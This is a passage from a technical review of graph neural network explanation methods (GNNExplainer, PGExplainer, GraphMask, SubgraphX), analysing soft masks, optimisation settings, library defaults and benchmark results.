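| Average graph, $a=b=0.5$ | 0.9 | 0.105 |

In the average graph, two edges with mask weights of 0.5 add up to one whole edge, and the loss reaches its minimum. But a quarter of the subgraphs that this graph represents contain no evidence. A size penalty does not help, because two edges at 0.5 add the same penalty as one edge at 1. If the explainer then keeps only edges above 0.5, it reports an empty subgraph, on which the GNN gives the label a probability of 0.1.

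The gap can also have the opposite sign. If the label needs both edges, with $p=0.1+0.8\cdot\max(0,\,a+b-1)$, the average graph at $a=b=0.5$ has a loss of 2.303, which is higher than the mean of 1.753 over the four subgraphs.

Ying and colleagues concede that the convexity assumption fails for real neural networks, but they found that, with penalties added, the optimisation often reaches a local minimum with a high-quality explanation. As one of their reviewers pointed out, they did not measure the gap between soft masks and discrete subgraphs. PGExplainer narrows this gap by sampling edge weights close to 0 or 1.

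### Gradient descent on the mask

GNNExplainer stores an unrestricted number, called a logit, for each edge in a matrix $M$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts each logit into a mask value between 0 and 1, and the edited graph is $A_c\odot\sigma(M)$, where $A_c$ is the adjacency matrix of the computation graph. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer* adds two penalties to the loss for the edge mask:

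$$L(M)=-\ln P\big(y\mid A_c\odot\sigma(M),X_c\big)+\lambda_1\sum_{e}m_e+\frac{\lambda_2}{E}\sum_{e}h(m_e)$$

Here $m_e=\sigma(M_e)$ is the mask value of edge $e$, $E$ is the number of edges, and $h(m)=-m\ln m-(1-m)\ln(1-m)$. The size penalty grows with the total mask weight. The entropy penalty is highest at 0.5 and vanishes at 0 and 1, so it pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1. Backpropagation through the fixed GNN gives a gradient for every logit $M_e$, and each step updates all the logits at once.

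Take a graph with one relevant edge, with mask value $a$, and one irrelevant edge, with mask value $b$. The loss is $-\ln(0.1+0.8a)+0.1(a+b)$, without an entropy penalty. Both logits start at 0, and each step subtracts the slope from the logit. The slope for the relevant edge is

$$\Big(\frac{-0.8}{0.1+0.8a}+0.1\Big)\,a(1-a)=(-1.6+0.1)\times0.25=-0.375$$

Its logit rises to 0.375, and $a$ becomes 0.59. Only the size penalty acts on the irrelevant edge, with a slope of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so $b$ falls to 0.494.

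| Steps | Relevant edge $a$ | Irrelevant edge $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.494 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.488 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.13 |

The second edge in this example has no effect on the GNN's output, but its mask value is still 0.44 after ten steps. This is what remains of the starting value, though a reader could mistake it for moderate importance. A threshold of 0.4 would keep both edges after ten steps but only the relevant one after a hundred, so the edges in the explanation depend on both the stopping point and the threshold.

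The ranking also depends on the starting values. If the relevant edge starts with a logit of −0.5 and the irrelevant one with 0.5, then after two steps the mask values are 0.58 and 0.61, and the irrelevant edge ranks first. The relevant edge overtakes it on the third step. With enough steps, the relevant edge always ranks first in this example, because the loss has a single minimum. The loss for a real GNN can have many minima, and the starting values then affect which one the optimisation reaches.

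### Settings, starting points and thresholds

The name "GNNExplainer" covers more than one procedure, because the settings in the 2019 paper differ from the defaults in the GNN libraries PyTorch Geometric, DGL and DIG.

| Setting | 2019 paper | PyTorch Geometric | DGL | DIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Steps | 100–300 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Edge size penalty | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
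| Edge entropy penalty | no value given | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| Feature size penalty | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Feature entropy penalty | no value given | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The paper also lists a penalty of 0.5 based on the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the adjacency matrix and the node degrees. PyTorch Geometric's version omits this penalty.

Both the paper and PyTorch Geometric use the Adam optimiser, not the plain gradient descent of the two-edge example. Adam divides each logit's step by a running average of the size of its past gradients. A logit with a steady gradient therefore moves by about the learning rate at each step, whether that gradient is large or tiny. A hundred steps of 0.01 move it by about 1, so a mask value that starts at 0.5 can reach only about 0.73 or 0.27. PyTorch Geometric's tutorial *explain.rst* uses 200 steps, which widens the range to about 0.12 to 0.88.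 With the paper's learning rate of 0.001, even 300 steps from 0.5 would end between 0.43 and 0.57.

With these defaults, the mask is therefore still soft when the search stops, despite the entropy penalty. Its values are also a poor guide to how strongly an edge matters. An edge that raises the label's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and an edge that barely outweighs the size penalty can both finish near 0.7.

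An example in DGL's documentation has this pattern. For a prediction on one graph, the feature mask has seven values, all between 0.236 and 0.296, and the edge mask begins with 0.215 and 0.224. Converted back to logits, the seven feature values average −1.04, as they would if every logit had started near 0 and moved down for all 100 steps. Their standard deviation is 0.096. PyTorch Geometric initialises its feature logits randomly, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If DGL does the same, the random start alone could account for the whole spread, and the ranking of the seven features might mean nothing.

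The entropy penalty can preserve such accidents. It pushes every edge away from 0.5 in whichever direction the edge already leans. For an edge with practically no effect on the prediction, the two penalties together have a slope of

$$m(1-m)\Big(\lambda_1-\frac{\lambda_2\,\ell}{E}\Big)$$

where $\ell$ is the edge's logit. With PyTorch Geometric's defaults, the slope changes sign at $\ell=0.005E$. For a molecule with 30 atoms and 60 directed edges, the turning point is 0.3, and the random starting logits have a standard deviation of 0.26. About 12% of such edges would start above the turning point, and the penalties would then push them up.

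PyTorch Geometric also uses the first step to decide which edges took part in the prediction, discarding any edge whose gradient is exactly zero at that step. This sensibly removes edges outside the computation graph, but it can remove others. In the earlier example of the GNN that needs both edges, $p$ stays at 0.1 until $a+b$ exceeds 1. The starting values lie close to 0.5, and in half of all runs their sum falls below 1. Both gradients are then exactly zero, and the code discards the only two edges that matter. An exact zero is much less likely in a large GNN because it has many units, but the example shows how an explanation can depend on the random seed.

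The last stage is thresholding. Ying and colleagues used the highest threshold that left an explanation of at least a set size, and kept all edges tied at that threshold. For node predictions, they then kept only the connected component containing the node being explained. The minimum size was that of the correct explanation on the synthetic benchmarks and 10 on real data. By default, PyTorch Geometric's *explainer.py* applies no threshold and returns the soft mask.

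Choosing edges by rank avoids the problem of the narrow range, but the reported subgraph still differs greatly from the edited graph. Suppose the mask ends with 10 edges at 0.73 and 90 at 0.27. In the edited graph, the 10 edges in the explanation have a total weight of 7.3, and the 90 that the explainer removes have 24.3. The GNN's final output depended on both groups. This may be one reason GNNExplainer's subgraphs on BA-Shapes so often failed to reproduce the original label.

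A reviewer of Ying and colleagues' paper asked how they could be sure that the size limits and other restrictions were not "contaminating the explanation", and requested an experiment switching the penalties on and off. The published paper does not include such an experiment. Another reviewer called the threshold arbitrary.

### Where the mask enters the layer

In practice, the mask can enter a GNN layer at more than one point, and the choice changes the edited graph. The expression $A_c\odot\sigma(M)$ suggests one option, in which the GNN computes everything from a weighted adjacency matrix.

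A graph convolutional network first gives each node a self-loop, an edge to itself, so that the node keeps part of its own representation. It then weights the message from node $j$ to node $i$ by $1/\sqrt{d_id_j}$, where $d$ is the number of edges at a node, including the self-loop. On a cycle, every node has $d=3$, so its own representation and the messages from its two neighbours each have weight 1/3. A soft mask could set every edge of the cycle to 0.5 and leave the self-loops unchanged.

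If the layer recomputes the degrees from the masked edges, each node has $d=1+0.5+0.5=2$, so its own weight is 1/2 and each neighbour's is 0.5/2 = 1/4. If the layer instead keeps the original weights and scales the finished messages, the node's own weight stays at 1/3 and each neighbour's falls to 1/6.

| Treatment of the mask | Self | Each neighbour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
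| Recompute degrees | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Scale messages | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing* multiplies each message by its mask value just before aggregation and gives added self-loops a fixed value of 1. According to PyTorch Geometric's *create_gnn.rst*, a tutorial on writing GNN layers, the degree weights are typically computed before message passing begins, so the mask does not affect them.

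On a cycle whose nodes all have the same features, recomputing the degrees leaves every output unchanged because the weights still add up to 1, while scaling the messages shrinks each output by a third. If three layers do this and nothing else changes the signal, it falls to 8/27, or about 30%, of its original strength. This shrinkage alone could change the prediction of a classifier that responds to the overall size of the representations. In a less regular graph, the two treatments also alter the balance between a node and its neighbours.

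As the mask values approach 0, recomputing degrees becomes ordinary edge deletion, and scaling messages becomes the message suppression that Di Mauro and colleagues contrast with deletion. Two implementations of the same formula can therefore explain the same GNN with different edits.

PyTorch Geometric's *utils.py* applies one edge mask to every message-passing layer. At the start of the search, all mask values are near 0.5, so a message that crosses three edges arrives with about one eighth of its strength, while a node's own information passes through the self-loops at full strength. The first edited graph therefore reduces the influence of distant nodes before the mask has been optimised.

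The mask can also make an undirected graph directed. PyTorch Geometric learns a separate mask value for each direction of an edge, so the message from node 1 to node 2 can end up at 0.7 and the message from node 2 to node 1 at 0.3. DIG has an option that forces the two values to be equal, but it is off by default.

### The feature mask

GNNExplainer can learn a second mask, $F$, with one value for each feature. The obvious way to apply it is to multiply each feature by its mask value, so that a fully masked feature becomes zero. Ying and colleagues point out that this overlooks features that matter but have values near zero. In a molecule, a 0 in the nitrogen column means that an atom is not nitrogen, which can matter to the prediction. Multiplying that 0 by any mask value leaves it at 0, so the output does not change and the feature looks unimportant.

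Their solution is to replace removed features with sampled values:

$$X=Z+(X_S-Z)\odot F$$

$Z$ is drawn at random from the feature values of the nodes in question. The formula keeps the original value where $F$ is 1 and replaces it with the sampled value where $F$ is 0. It can be rearranged as $X_S\odot F+Z\odot(1-F)$, the same blend that Dabkowski and Gal use for images. Like their method, GNNExplainer keeps drawing new replacements.

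Sampling avoids giving zero a special role, but it can still produce impossible nodes. Suppose three columns mark carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, and a carbon atom has the code (1, 0, 0). If the mask keeps the carbon column and sampling fills the other two from a nitrogen atom, the result is (1, 1, 0), an atom of two elements. The GNN's response to this node is introduced evidence, just as its response to a fractional edge is.

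PyTorch Geometric leaves out the sampling and multiplies the features by the mask. A feature that is 0 at every node then has a mask gradient of exactly zero, so the code sets its importance to 0 no matter how the GNN uses it.

### The 2019 results

Ying and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with two alternatives on four synthetic node-classification benchmarks: BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles, Tree-Grid and BA-Community, which joins two BA-Shapes graphs and adds node features. The first ranked edges by the gradient of the GNN's loss. The second trained a separate graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and averaged those weights across its layers. They scored each method by how well its edge weights separated the edges of the planted motif from the rest.

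GNNExplainer did 17.1% better than the alternatives on average, and up to 43.0% better on Tree-Grid, which the paper describes as the hardest of the four datasets. The attention weights came from a different network, so that comparison reflects both the quality of the explanations and what each network had learned. The evidence on real data was visual. In Reddit discussions, for example, GNNExplainer highlighted two or three central users in question-and-answer threads and tree-like patterns in general debates.

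GNNExplainer did less well in later tests. In *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Spinelli, Scardapane and Uncini (2021) measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a motif edge receives a higher mask value than an edge outside the motif. Guessing gives 0.5. GNNExplainer scored 0.763 on BA-Shapes and 0.668 on Tree-Grid, but only 0.479 on Tree-Cycles and 0.491 on BA-2motifs, although the GNNs classified at least 97% of the test cases correctly on all four datasets. Ying and colleagues had shown GNNExplainer finding the cycles in Tree-Cycles, so the result there evidently depends on the trained network, the settings or both.

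### Stability on random graphs

A more recent test concerns features instead of motifs. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, trained GNNs to distinguish two kinds of 300-node random graph. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, edges are placed at random, so most nodes have a similar number of them. A Barabási–Albert graph has a few hubs with many edges. Each node had four features: its degree, its neighbours' average degree, its clustering coefficient (how often its neighbours are connected to each other) and its core number (how densely connected its part of the graph is).

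They used three architectures (a graph convolutional network, a graph attention network and a graph isomorphism network) with one to four layers. Every GNN reached 100% accuracy. They then ran GNNExplainer from PyTorch Geometric and averaged each feature's mask values over all nodes in a graph.

The two kinds of graph differ mainly in how degrees are distributed, so Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov expected degree to be the most important feature. In most cases, the neighbours' average degree and the core number were equally or more important. The ranking changed with the GNN's architecture, the number of layers, the size of the node representations and the random seed used for training.

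Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov repeated the experiment on randomised versions of four real networks: the internet, US airports, human protein interactions and a web of trust between users of encryption software. For each network, the GNN had to distinguish three levels of randomisation. The first preserved only the number of edges, the second also preserved the degree of every node, and the third also preserved the pattern of which degrees connect to which. Accuracy was again perfect, and the importance of the features varied even more. Yet the average results were similar across the four networks, which surprised them because the networks are so different.

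The mismatch with theory is weaker evidence against GNNExplainer than it appears. The GNNs classified a graph by averaging its node representations, and the two kinds of random graph had about the same average degree, so averaging the degree feature hardly separates them. The neighbours' average degree separates the two kinds better, because hubs raise it for all their neighbours. A GNN could therefore rely on that feature, and GNNExplainer would then be right to rank it first.

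The one result that matched the theory is also open to doubt. The clustering coefficient had low importance in every model that distinguished Erdős–Rényi from Barabási–Albert graphs. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov expected this because the coefficient is low in both types of graph. But PyTorch Geometric multiplies features by the mask, and scaling a number already close to 0 changes it little, so this feature would tend to get a low score even if the GNN had learned to use it.

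The effect of the seed is the most worrying finding, and Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov offer two explanations for it. The new seed may have produced a GNN that relies on different features, in which case GNNExplainer could be describing each network correctly. Alternatively, GNNExplainer may have settled in a different minimum. Their experiment changed the GNN along with the seed, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

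Older results make the first explanation plausible. Spinelli and colleagues developed a training method that repeatedly runs a short GNNExplainer search and adjusts the GNN to make the search easier. On BA-Shapes, the GNNs trained this way were as accurate on test data as ordinary ones, but GNNExplainer's AUC rose from 0.763 to 0.851, and its loss started and ended lower. On Tree-Grid, the AUC fell from 0.668 to 0.628, again with almost no change in accuracy. GNNExplainer's results can therefore differ considerably between GNNs that are almost equally accurate.

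Spinelli and colleagues also repeated the explanation step ten times with different seeds. The standard deviation of GNNExplainer's AUC on ordinary GNNs was between 0.002 and 0.019, so the explainer's randomness hardly changed the average score on those benchmarks. But an average over many nodes can stay the same while the explanations of individual nodes change, and a user usually wants an explanation for one node.

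## Nearly discrete masks from a shared network: PGExplainer

PGExplainer trains one small neural network that can score any edge in any graph, whereas GNNExplainer fits a separate mask to every prediction. PGExplainer also draws random edge weights from its scores, which is meant to keep most of them close to 0 or 1, while GNNExplainer runs the GNN on a single average graph. Luo and colleagues keep GNNExplainer's mutual-information objective but explain only edges, not node features.

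Sampling could reduce the artefacts that fractional edges cause, but the settings in the 2020 paper remove most of this benefit. A shared network could also make it harder for a mask to exploit peculiarities of the model, but the evidence for this is indirect.

### One score for each edge

PGExplainer first runs the GNN on the original graph and stores the final representation $z_i$ of every node. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of fully connected layers, then turns the representations at the two ends of an edge into a score:

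$$\text{graph tasks:}\quad \omega_{ij}=\mathrm{MLP}([z_i;z_j])\qquad\qquad \text{node tasks:}\quad \omega_{ij}=\mathrm{MLP}([z_i;z_j;z_v])$$

The semicolons denote joining the vectors end to end, and $v$ is the node whose prediction is being explained. Node tasks include $z_v$ because the same edge can matter to the prediction for one node and not for another. The score $\omega$ can be any real number, and $\sigma(\omega)$ is the probability of keeping the edge. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 3 gives about 0.95.

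In the 2020 experiments, each representation has 20 numbers and the MLP has a hidden layer of 64 units, so PGExplainer trains about 2,700 weights for a graph task. The larger MUTAG dataset has 266,894 edges, counting both directions of each bond. To explain every molecule in it, GNNExplainer would have to fit a separate mask value for each edge.

The shared network also limits the masks that PGExplainer can produce, because two edges get the same score if their endpoints have the same representations. In a six-node cycle whose nodes have identical features, for example, every edge gets the same score. This excludes arbitrary patterns, but also some reasonable explanations. If either of two interchangeable edges would be enough for a prediction, GNNExplainer can select just one, while PGExplainer has to score them equally.

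### Drawing the edge weights

The obvious way to sample a subgraph is to flip a coin for each edge, with probability $\sigma(\omega)$ of keeping it. But the outcome of a coin flip is 0 or 1, with no slope that gradient descent could use to improve $\omega$. PGExplainer therefore draws each weight from the binary concrete distribution, a smooth approximation to the coin flip:

$$e=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\varepsilon-\log(1-\varepsilon)+\omega}{\tau}\right),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(0,1)$$

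All the randomness is in $\varepsilon$. Once the explainer has drawn it, the weight $e$ is a smooth function of $\omega$.

The temperature $\tau$ sets how close the weights come to 0 and 1, but it does not affect which side of 0.5 a weight falls on. At every temperature, $e$ exceeds 0.5 with probability $\sigma(\omega)$, as with the coin. For an edge with $\omega=0$ and a draw of $\varepsilon=0.7$, the numerator is $\log(0.7/0.3)=0.847$. Dividing by $\tau=5$ gives 0.169 and a weight of 0.542, while dividing by $\tau=0.1$ gives 8.47 and a weight of 0.9998.

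| Temperature | Weight $e$ at $\varepsilon=0.7$ | Slope of $e$ in $\omega$ at $\varepsilon=0.7$ | Share of all draws between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.542 | 0.050 | almost 100% |
| 2 | 0.604 | 0.120 | 98% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.210 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 0.002 | 11% |

A low temperature makes the weights nearly discrete, but it also makes training harder. The slope of the weight is $e(1-e)/\tau$, which is tiny when $e$ is close to 0 or 1. At $\tau=0.1$, the draw of 0.7 gives a slope about a hundredth of its value at $\tau=1$, while a draw of 0.5 would give a slope of 2.5. The average slope over all draws is still about 0.25, but roughly 80% of it comes from the 11% of draws that give a weight between 0.1 and 0.9. An explainer that takes only a few samples per step will often miss those draws, so its gradient will jump between nearly zero and very large values.

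Luo and colleagues write that they avoided low temperatures because these may hinder backpropagation. They found that relatively high temperatures worked well.

### The training loop

PGExplainer trains on a set of predictions:

1. For each prediction, it stores the node representations and the GNN's original output. For a node task, it first extracts the computation graph.
2. The MLP calculates a score $\omega$ for every edge.
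3. The explainer draws a fresh $\varepsilon$ for every edge and computes the weights. It does this $K$ times, which gives $K$ edited graphs.
4. It runs the GNN, with its weights fixed, on each edited graph.
5. It adds up the loss over all the samples and all the predictions in the set.
6. Backpropagation carries the loss back through the GNN and the edge weights to the MLP, and the optimiser updates only the MLP.

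Steps 2 to 6 make up one epoch, and the 2020 experiments ran 30 epochs with a learning rate of 0.003. The documentation example for PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.PGExplainer* uses the same values. After training, each new explanation requires one run of the GNN and one pass through the MLP. The explainer then ranks the edges by $\omega$, with no sampling, and reports the highest-ranked ones.

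The loss in step 5 is

$$L=-\sum_{i}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{c}P(c\mid G^{(i)})\,\log P(c\mid \hat G^{(i,k)})$$

where $G^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th original graph, $\hat G^{(i,k)}$ is its $k$-th edited version, and $c$ runs over the classes. GNNExplainer's loss looks only at the probability of one label, and lower is always better. This loss compares all the class probabilities and is lowest when the edited graph reproduces them, so it penalises a mask that makes the GNN more confident than it was originally.

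PGExplainer's loss should discourage one kind of introduced evidence. For the row of six nodes, halving every edge weight raised the probability of "tree" from 0.73 to 0.998. This would lower GNNExplainer's loss from 0.31 to 0.002, rewarding the artefact, but raise PGExplainer's from 0.58 to 1.62. The protection is weaker when the original prediction is already close to certain, because the probability cannot rise much further. It also fails if an artefact only compensates for evidence that the mask has removed.

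Luo and colleagues add a size penalty of 0.05 and an entropy penalty of 1.0. They write the size penalty as the sum of the absolute values of the scores $\omega$, but this would make unlikely edges more likely to be kept. An edge with a score of −3 has a 5% chance of being kept, and the penalty would pull its score towards 0, where the chance is 50%. Penalizing the edge weights themselves would keep the explanation small, as intended.

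They also propose a budget, which penalises the total edge weight only above a chosen limit, but leave it out of their comparisons. A budget restricts a soft mask only loosely, since a limit of 5 allows five edges at full weight or ten at half weight. Another optional penalty encourages neighbouring edges to be kept or dropped together. In one test in the later journal version, *Towards Inductive and Efficient Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues), this penalty reduced the average number of separate pieces in an explanation from 1.62 to 1.50.

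### Soft or nearly discrete?

Two surveys disagree about what the sampling achieves. Yuan and colleagues write that it largely alleviates the problem of introduced evidence, even though the masks are not strictly discrete. *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) states that PGExplainer learns a soft edge mask despite the sampling. What the sampling achieves depends on the temperature, which neither survey mentions in its account of the method.

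In the 2020 experiments, the temperature started at 5 and fell to 2 by the end of training. At a temperature of 2, an edge with $\omega=0$ gets a weight between 0.1 and 0.9 in 98% of draws. The scores move away from 0 as the MLP learns, but they have to move far before the weights become nearly discrete. An edge with $\omega=5$ has a 99.3% probability of being kept, but about 35% of its draws fall between 0.1 and 0.9 at $\tau=2$, and almost all of them do at the starting temperature.

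PGExplainer averages the loss over its samples, which is the right order of operations, but the samples contain fractional edges. The earlier example of a GNN for which either of two edges is enough shows how this affects the loss. The figures below are again calculated with both probabilities at 0.5 and the loss on the predicted label.

| How the explainer evaluates the two edges | Loss |
|---|---|
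| One average graph (GNNExplainer) | 0.105 |
| Binary concrete samples, $\tau=5$ | about 0.15 |
| Binary concrete samples, $\tau=2$ | about 0.22 |
| Binary concrete samples, $\tau=1$ | 0.31 |
| Ordinary subgraphs | 0.655 |

At the lowest temperature Luo and colleagues used, sampling closes only about a fifth of the gap between the average graph and the ordinary subgraphs.

Yuan and colleagues are therefore right about what the binary concrete distribution can do at a low temperature, but Wu and colleagues are right about PGExplainer as Luo and colleagues trained it. PGExplainer reports an ordinary subgraph, but at the temperatures they used, it was rarely tested on one during training. This may also be why it did hardly any better than GNNExplainer when Himmelhuber and colleagues converted the masks into subgraphs.

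Sampling can help even when it doesn't make the weights discrete. The journal version by Luo and colleagues reduces the noise by drawing $\varepsilon$ from a narrower range around 0.5. When the range shrinks to a single point, the weight becomes $\sigma(\omega/\tau)$, an ordinary soft mask from a shared network. Sampling consistently improved the explanations on MUTAG, but on Tree-Cycles it beat the version without noise only at some intermediate noise levels. The benefit may come from the noise itself, since a mask that must work under many random weights cannot depend on an exact combination of them. Dabkowski and Gal had a similar reason for drawing a new replacement image each time.

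### Whether sharing restrains the masks

Dabkowski and Gal argue that a shared network cannot easily tailor a mask to each input, and this should apply to PGExplainer to some extent. Its MLP has far fewer weights than the dataset has edges, and it must assign equal scores to edges that the GNN represents identically.

A shared network makes irregular artefacts harder to produce, but it can still easily learn uniform ones. For instance, changing a single number in the MLP, its final bias, adds the same amount to every score. This can weaken every edge in every graph, as in the half-weight cycle.

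In a node task, PGExplainer's MLP also takes $z_v$ as an input, and the GNN's classifier computes the label from $z_v$. The MLP can therefore learn one masking pattern for nodes that the GNN assigns to one class and another for the rest. GraphMask's shared rule does not have this information. Its success on the star-shaped graphs is the clearest evidence that sharing can help, but that result may not apply to a method whose inputs determine the prediction.

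Luo and colleagues tested how well the MLP generalises by training it on 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 30 predictions and scoring its explanations of other predictions. With more training examples, the scores rose and varied less between runs, though a handful of examples already gave fairly good results. This fits the idea that a shared network finds recurring patterns, but it does not show that those patterns are free of introduced evidence, because an artefact that works on 30 graphs may also work on the next one. A more direct test would fit the same MLP separately to each graph, then compare how often the shared and separate versions produce explanations that keep the original label when the GNN receives them as ordinary subgraphs.

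In the journal version, Luo and colleagues replaced the MLP explanation network with a linear model, a deeper MLP and a graph convolutional network, and found that the change made little difference to PGExplainer's performance on four datasets. They conclude that the GNN's representations already contain what the explainer needs.

PGExplainer includes $z_v$ so that it can rank edges differently for different target nodes, but a linear model cannot do this because it adds the same contribution from $z_v$ to every edge in an explanation. In the node benchmarks Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid, the GNN has to tell motif nodes from the rest, so its representations should encode which nodes belong to a motif. An explainer could then score well by favouring edges between motif nodes, even if they belong to a different motif from the one that mattered.

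Luo and colleagues say that sharing the explainer network provides a "global view" of the GNN. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer asked them to avoid describing the explanations as global. PGExplainer does apply the same rule everywhere, but that rule is itself a neural network, and the user still receives an explanation of one prediction.

### The 2020 results and the later tests

The main results are AUC scores for separating motif edges from other edges. Luo and colleagues report gains of up to 13.0% on node tasks and 24.7% on graph tasks. The journal version repeats these results and adds a second comparison that replaces the GNN design from the GNNExplainer paper with an ordinary graph convolutional network (GCN).

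| Dataset | GNNExplainer, 2020 | PGExplainer, 2020 | GNNExplainer, GCN | PGExplainer, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.925 | 0.963 | 0.742 | 0.999 |
| BA-Community | 0.836 | 0.945 | 0.708 | 0.825 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.948 | 0.987 | 0.540 | 0.762 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.875 | 0.907 | 0.714 | 0.683 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.742 | 0.926 | 0.498 | 0.566 |
| MUTAG | 0.727 | 0.873 | 0.587 | 0.843 |

PGExplainer's headline gain of 24.7% is measured against GNNExplainer on BA-2motifs. A simpler gradient method scored 0.773 on that dataset, and the gain over it is 19.8%. On MUTAG, the reported gain of 11.5% is instead measured against the best competitor, a gradient method that scored 0.783. The gain over GNNExplainer there would be 20.1%.

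Luo and colleagues probably copied GNNExplainer's four scores on the node tasks from the 2019 paper by Ying and colleagues. These scores have no standard deviations, unlike GNNExplainer's scores on the graph tasks. On Tree-Grid, GNNExplainer's 0.875 is 43.0% higher than the attention baseline's 0.612, which is exactly the lead that Ying and colleagues published. If they did copy the scores, PGExplainer and GNNExplainer explained different trained GNNs, which can change the scores considerably even when the GNNs are equally accurate.

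The comparison on GCNs is fairer because both explainers ran under the same conditions. It used code that Holdijk and colleagues wrote to replicate PGExplainer for the ML Reproducibility Challenge 2020. PGExplainer mostly kept its advantage over GNNExplainer, doing better on five of the six datasets and slightly worse on Tree-Grid. But its absolute performance dropped. On BA-2motifs, its score fell from 0.926 to 0.566, barely better than guessing, even though the GCN classified 95% of the test graphs correctly.

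Luo and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the GCN performing worse than the specially designed GNN. But on Tree-Grid, test accuracy fell only from 94% to 93%, while PGExplainer's AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.683. The comparison changed both the architecture and the code, and either could have affected the explanations without affecting accuracy much.

PGExplainer's speed advantage is clearer. Once trained, it took 6.36 milliseconds per explanation on Tree-Cycles, 108 times faster than GNNExplainer's 690.13. The smallest speedup was 12 times, on BA-2motifs. These ratios leave out training, which took about 6 seconds on Tree-Cycles and 43 on MUTAG. Including training, PGExplainer saves time after about 9 explanations on Tree-Cycles and about 107 on MUTAG, so GNNExplainer would be quicker for explaining a single molecule.

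In *BetaExplainer*, Sloneker, Patel and colleagues (2024) cite a benchmark on simulated graphs in which PGExplainer often did worse than most other methods. They left PGExplainer out of their own comparison partly for that reason. Their explainer also samples edge weights, but from a Beta distribution that it fits to each graph. A Beta distribution can concentrate the weights near 0 and 1 or spread them out, and its width gives an estimate of how uncertain each edge's importance is.

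The journal version also trains the GNN and the explanation network together, so that the GNN learns to classify both the sampled graphs and the originals. On Tree-Grid, this raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.82 and left accuracy almost unchanged. Joint training removes one problem, because the GNN is now trained on graphs with fractional edges. But the GNN is no longer fixed, so the method loses the protection a fixed GNN gives against the learned codes that Jethani and colleagues described. Joint training also produces a new GNN, so it cannot explain one that is already in use.

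### What takes the place of a dropped edge

PGExplainer and GNNExplainer both multiply an edge by a number, so an edge with weight 0 leaves nothing behind. GraphMask instead fills the place of each dropped message with its learned vector. With $m$ as the original message, $g$ as the decision to keep it and $b$ as the learned vector, the message becomes

$$\tilde m = g\,m+(1-g)\,b$$

which is the same blend that Dabkowski and Gal used for images, applied to messages instead of pixels. GraphMask learns $b$ together with the rule for dropping edges, by making the predictions on the edited graphs match the originals across the whole dataset.

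For the earlier node that averages the messages 9, 3 and 0, keeping only the first message changed the average from 4 to 9 under deletion and to 3 under suppression. Replacing each of the other two with $b$ instead gives $(9+2b)/3$, which is 4 when $b=1.5$. The node still receives three messages, so the average stays in its usual range, and the GNN loses only the information that distinguished the two replaced messages from a typical one.

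The learned vector $b$ is still an addition to the input, so it can introduce evidence. GraphMask uses the same vector for every graph, so $b$ cannot supply a different answer for each one, but it can still favor one class. Suppose 90% of the graphs belong to one class, and training produces a $b$ that resembles the messages common in that class. The GNN might then keep predicting that class after GraphMask has dropped most of the real messages, which would make them look unnecessary.

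The surveys also disagree about GraphMask's masks. Yuan and colleagues describe them as approximately discrete. Wu and colleagues describe them as strictly discrete because of a "straight-through" version of the sampling trick, in which the explainer rounds each weight to 0 or 1 when it runs the GNN but uses the slope of the unrounded weight when it updates the mask. The GNN then never receives a fractional message, even at a high temperature, but the gradient belongs to a slightly different function from the one the explainer evaluates. PGExplainer could use the same rounding, but adopting GraphMask's learned vector would be harder, because PGExplainer's mask acts on the graph's edges and an adjacency matrix cannot represent an edge that exists but whose message is hidden.

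## Searching over whole subgraphs: SubgraphX

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which searches the connected subgraphs of a graph, scores them with the Shapley value from game theory, and reports the best one under a size limit. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer instead adjust numbers on edges and convert them into a subgraph only at the end. Because SubgraphX never gives an edge a fractional weight, it is a good test of the view in Yuan and colleagues' earlier survey that discrete masks avoid introduced evidence.

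### The search tree

A graph usually has too many connected subgraphs to score them all, so SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree of subgraphs. The root is the whole input graph, and each step down the tree removes one node and its edges. If this splits the graph, the search keeps only the largest piece, so every subgraph in the tree is connected. A pass ends at a leaf, which is a subgraph within the size limit.

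For each move $a$, the search records the number of visits $C(a)$, the total reward $W(a)$ from those visits, the mean reward $Q(a)=W(a)/C(a)$, and the score $R(a)$ of the subgraph that the move produces. At each position it picks the move

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\left[\,Q(a)+\lambda R(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(b)}}{1+C(a)}\right]$$

The first term favours moves that have led to good leaves. The second favours moves that the search has rarely tried, especially if they produce a high-scoring subgraph. The constant $\lambda$, which was 5 or 10 in the 2021 experiments, sets the balance between them.

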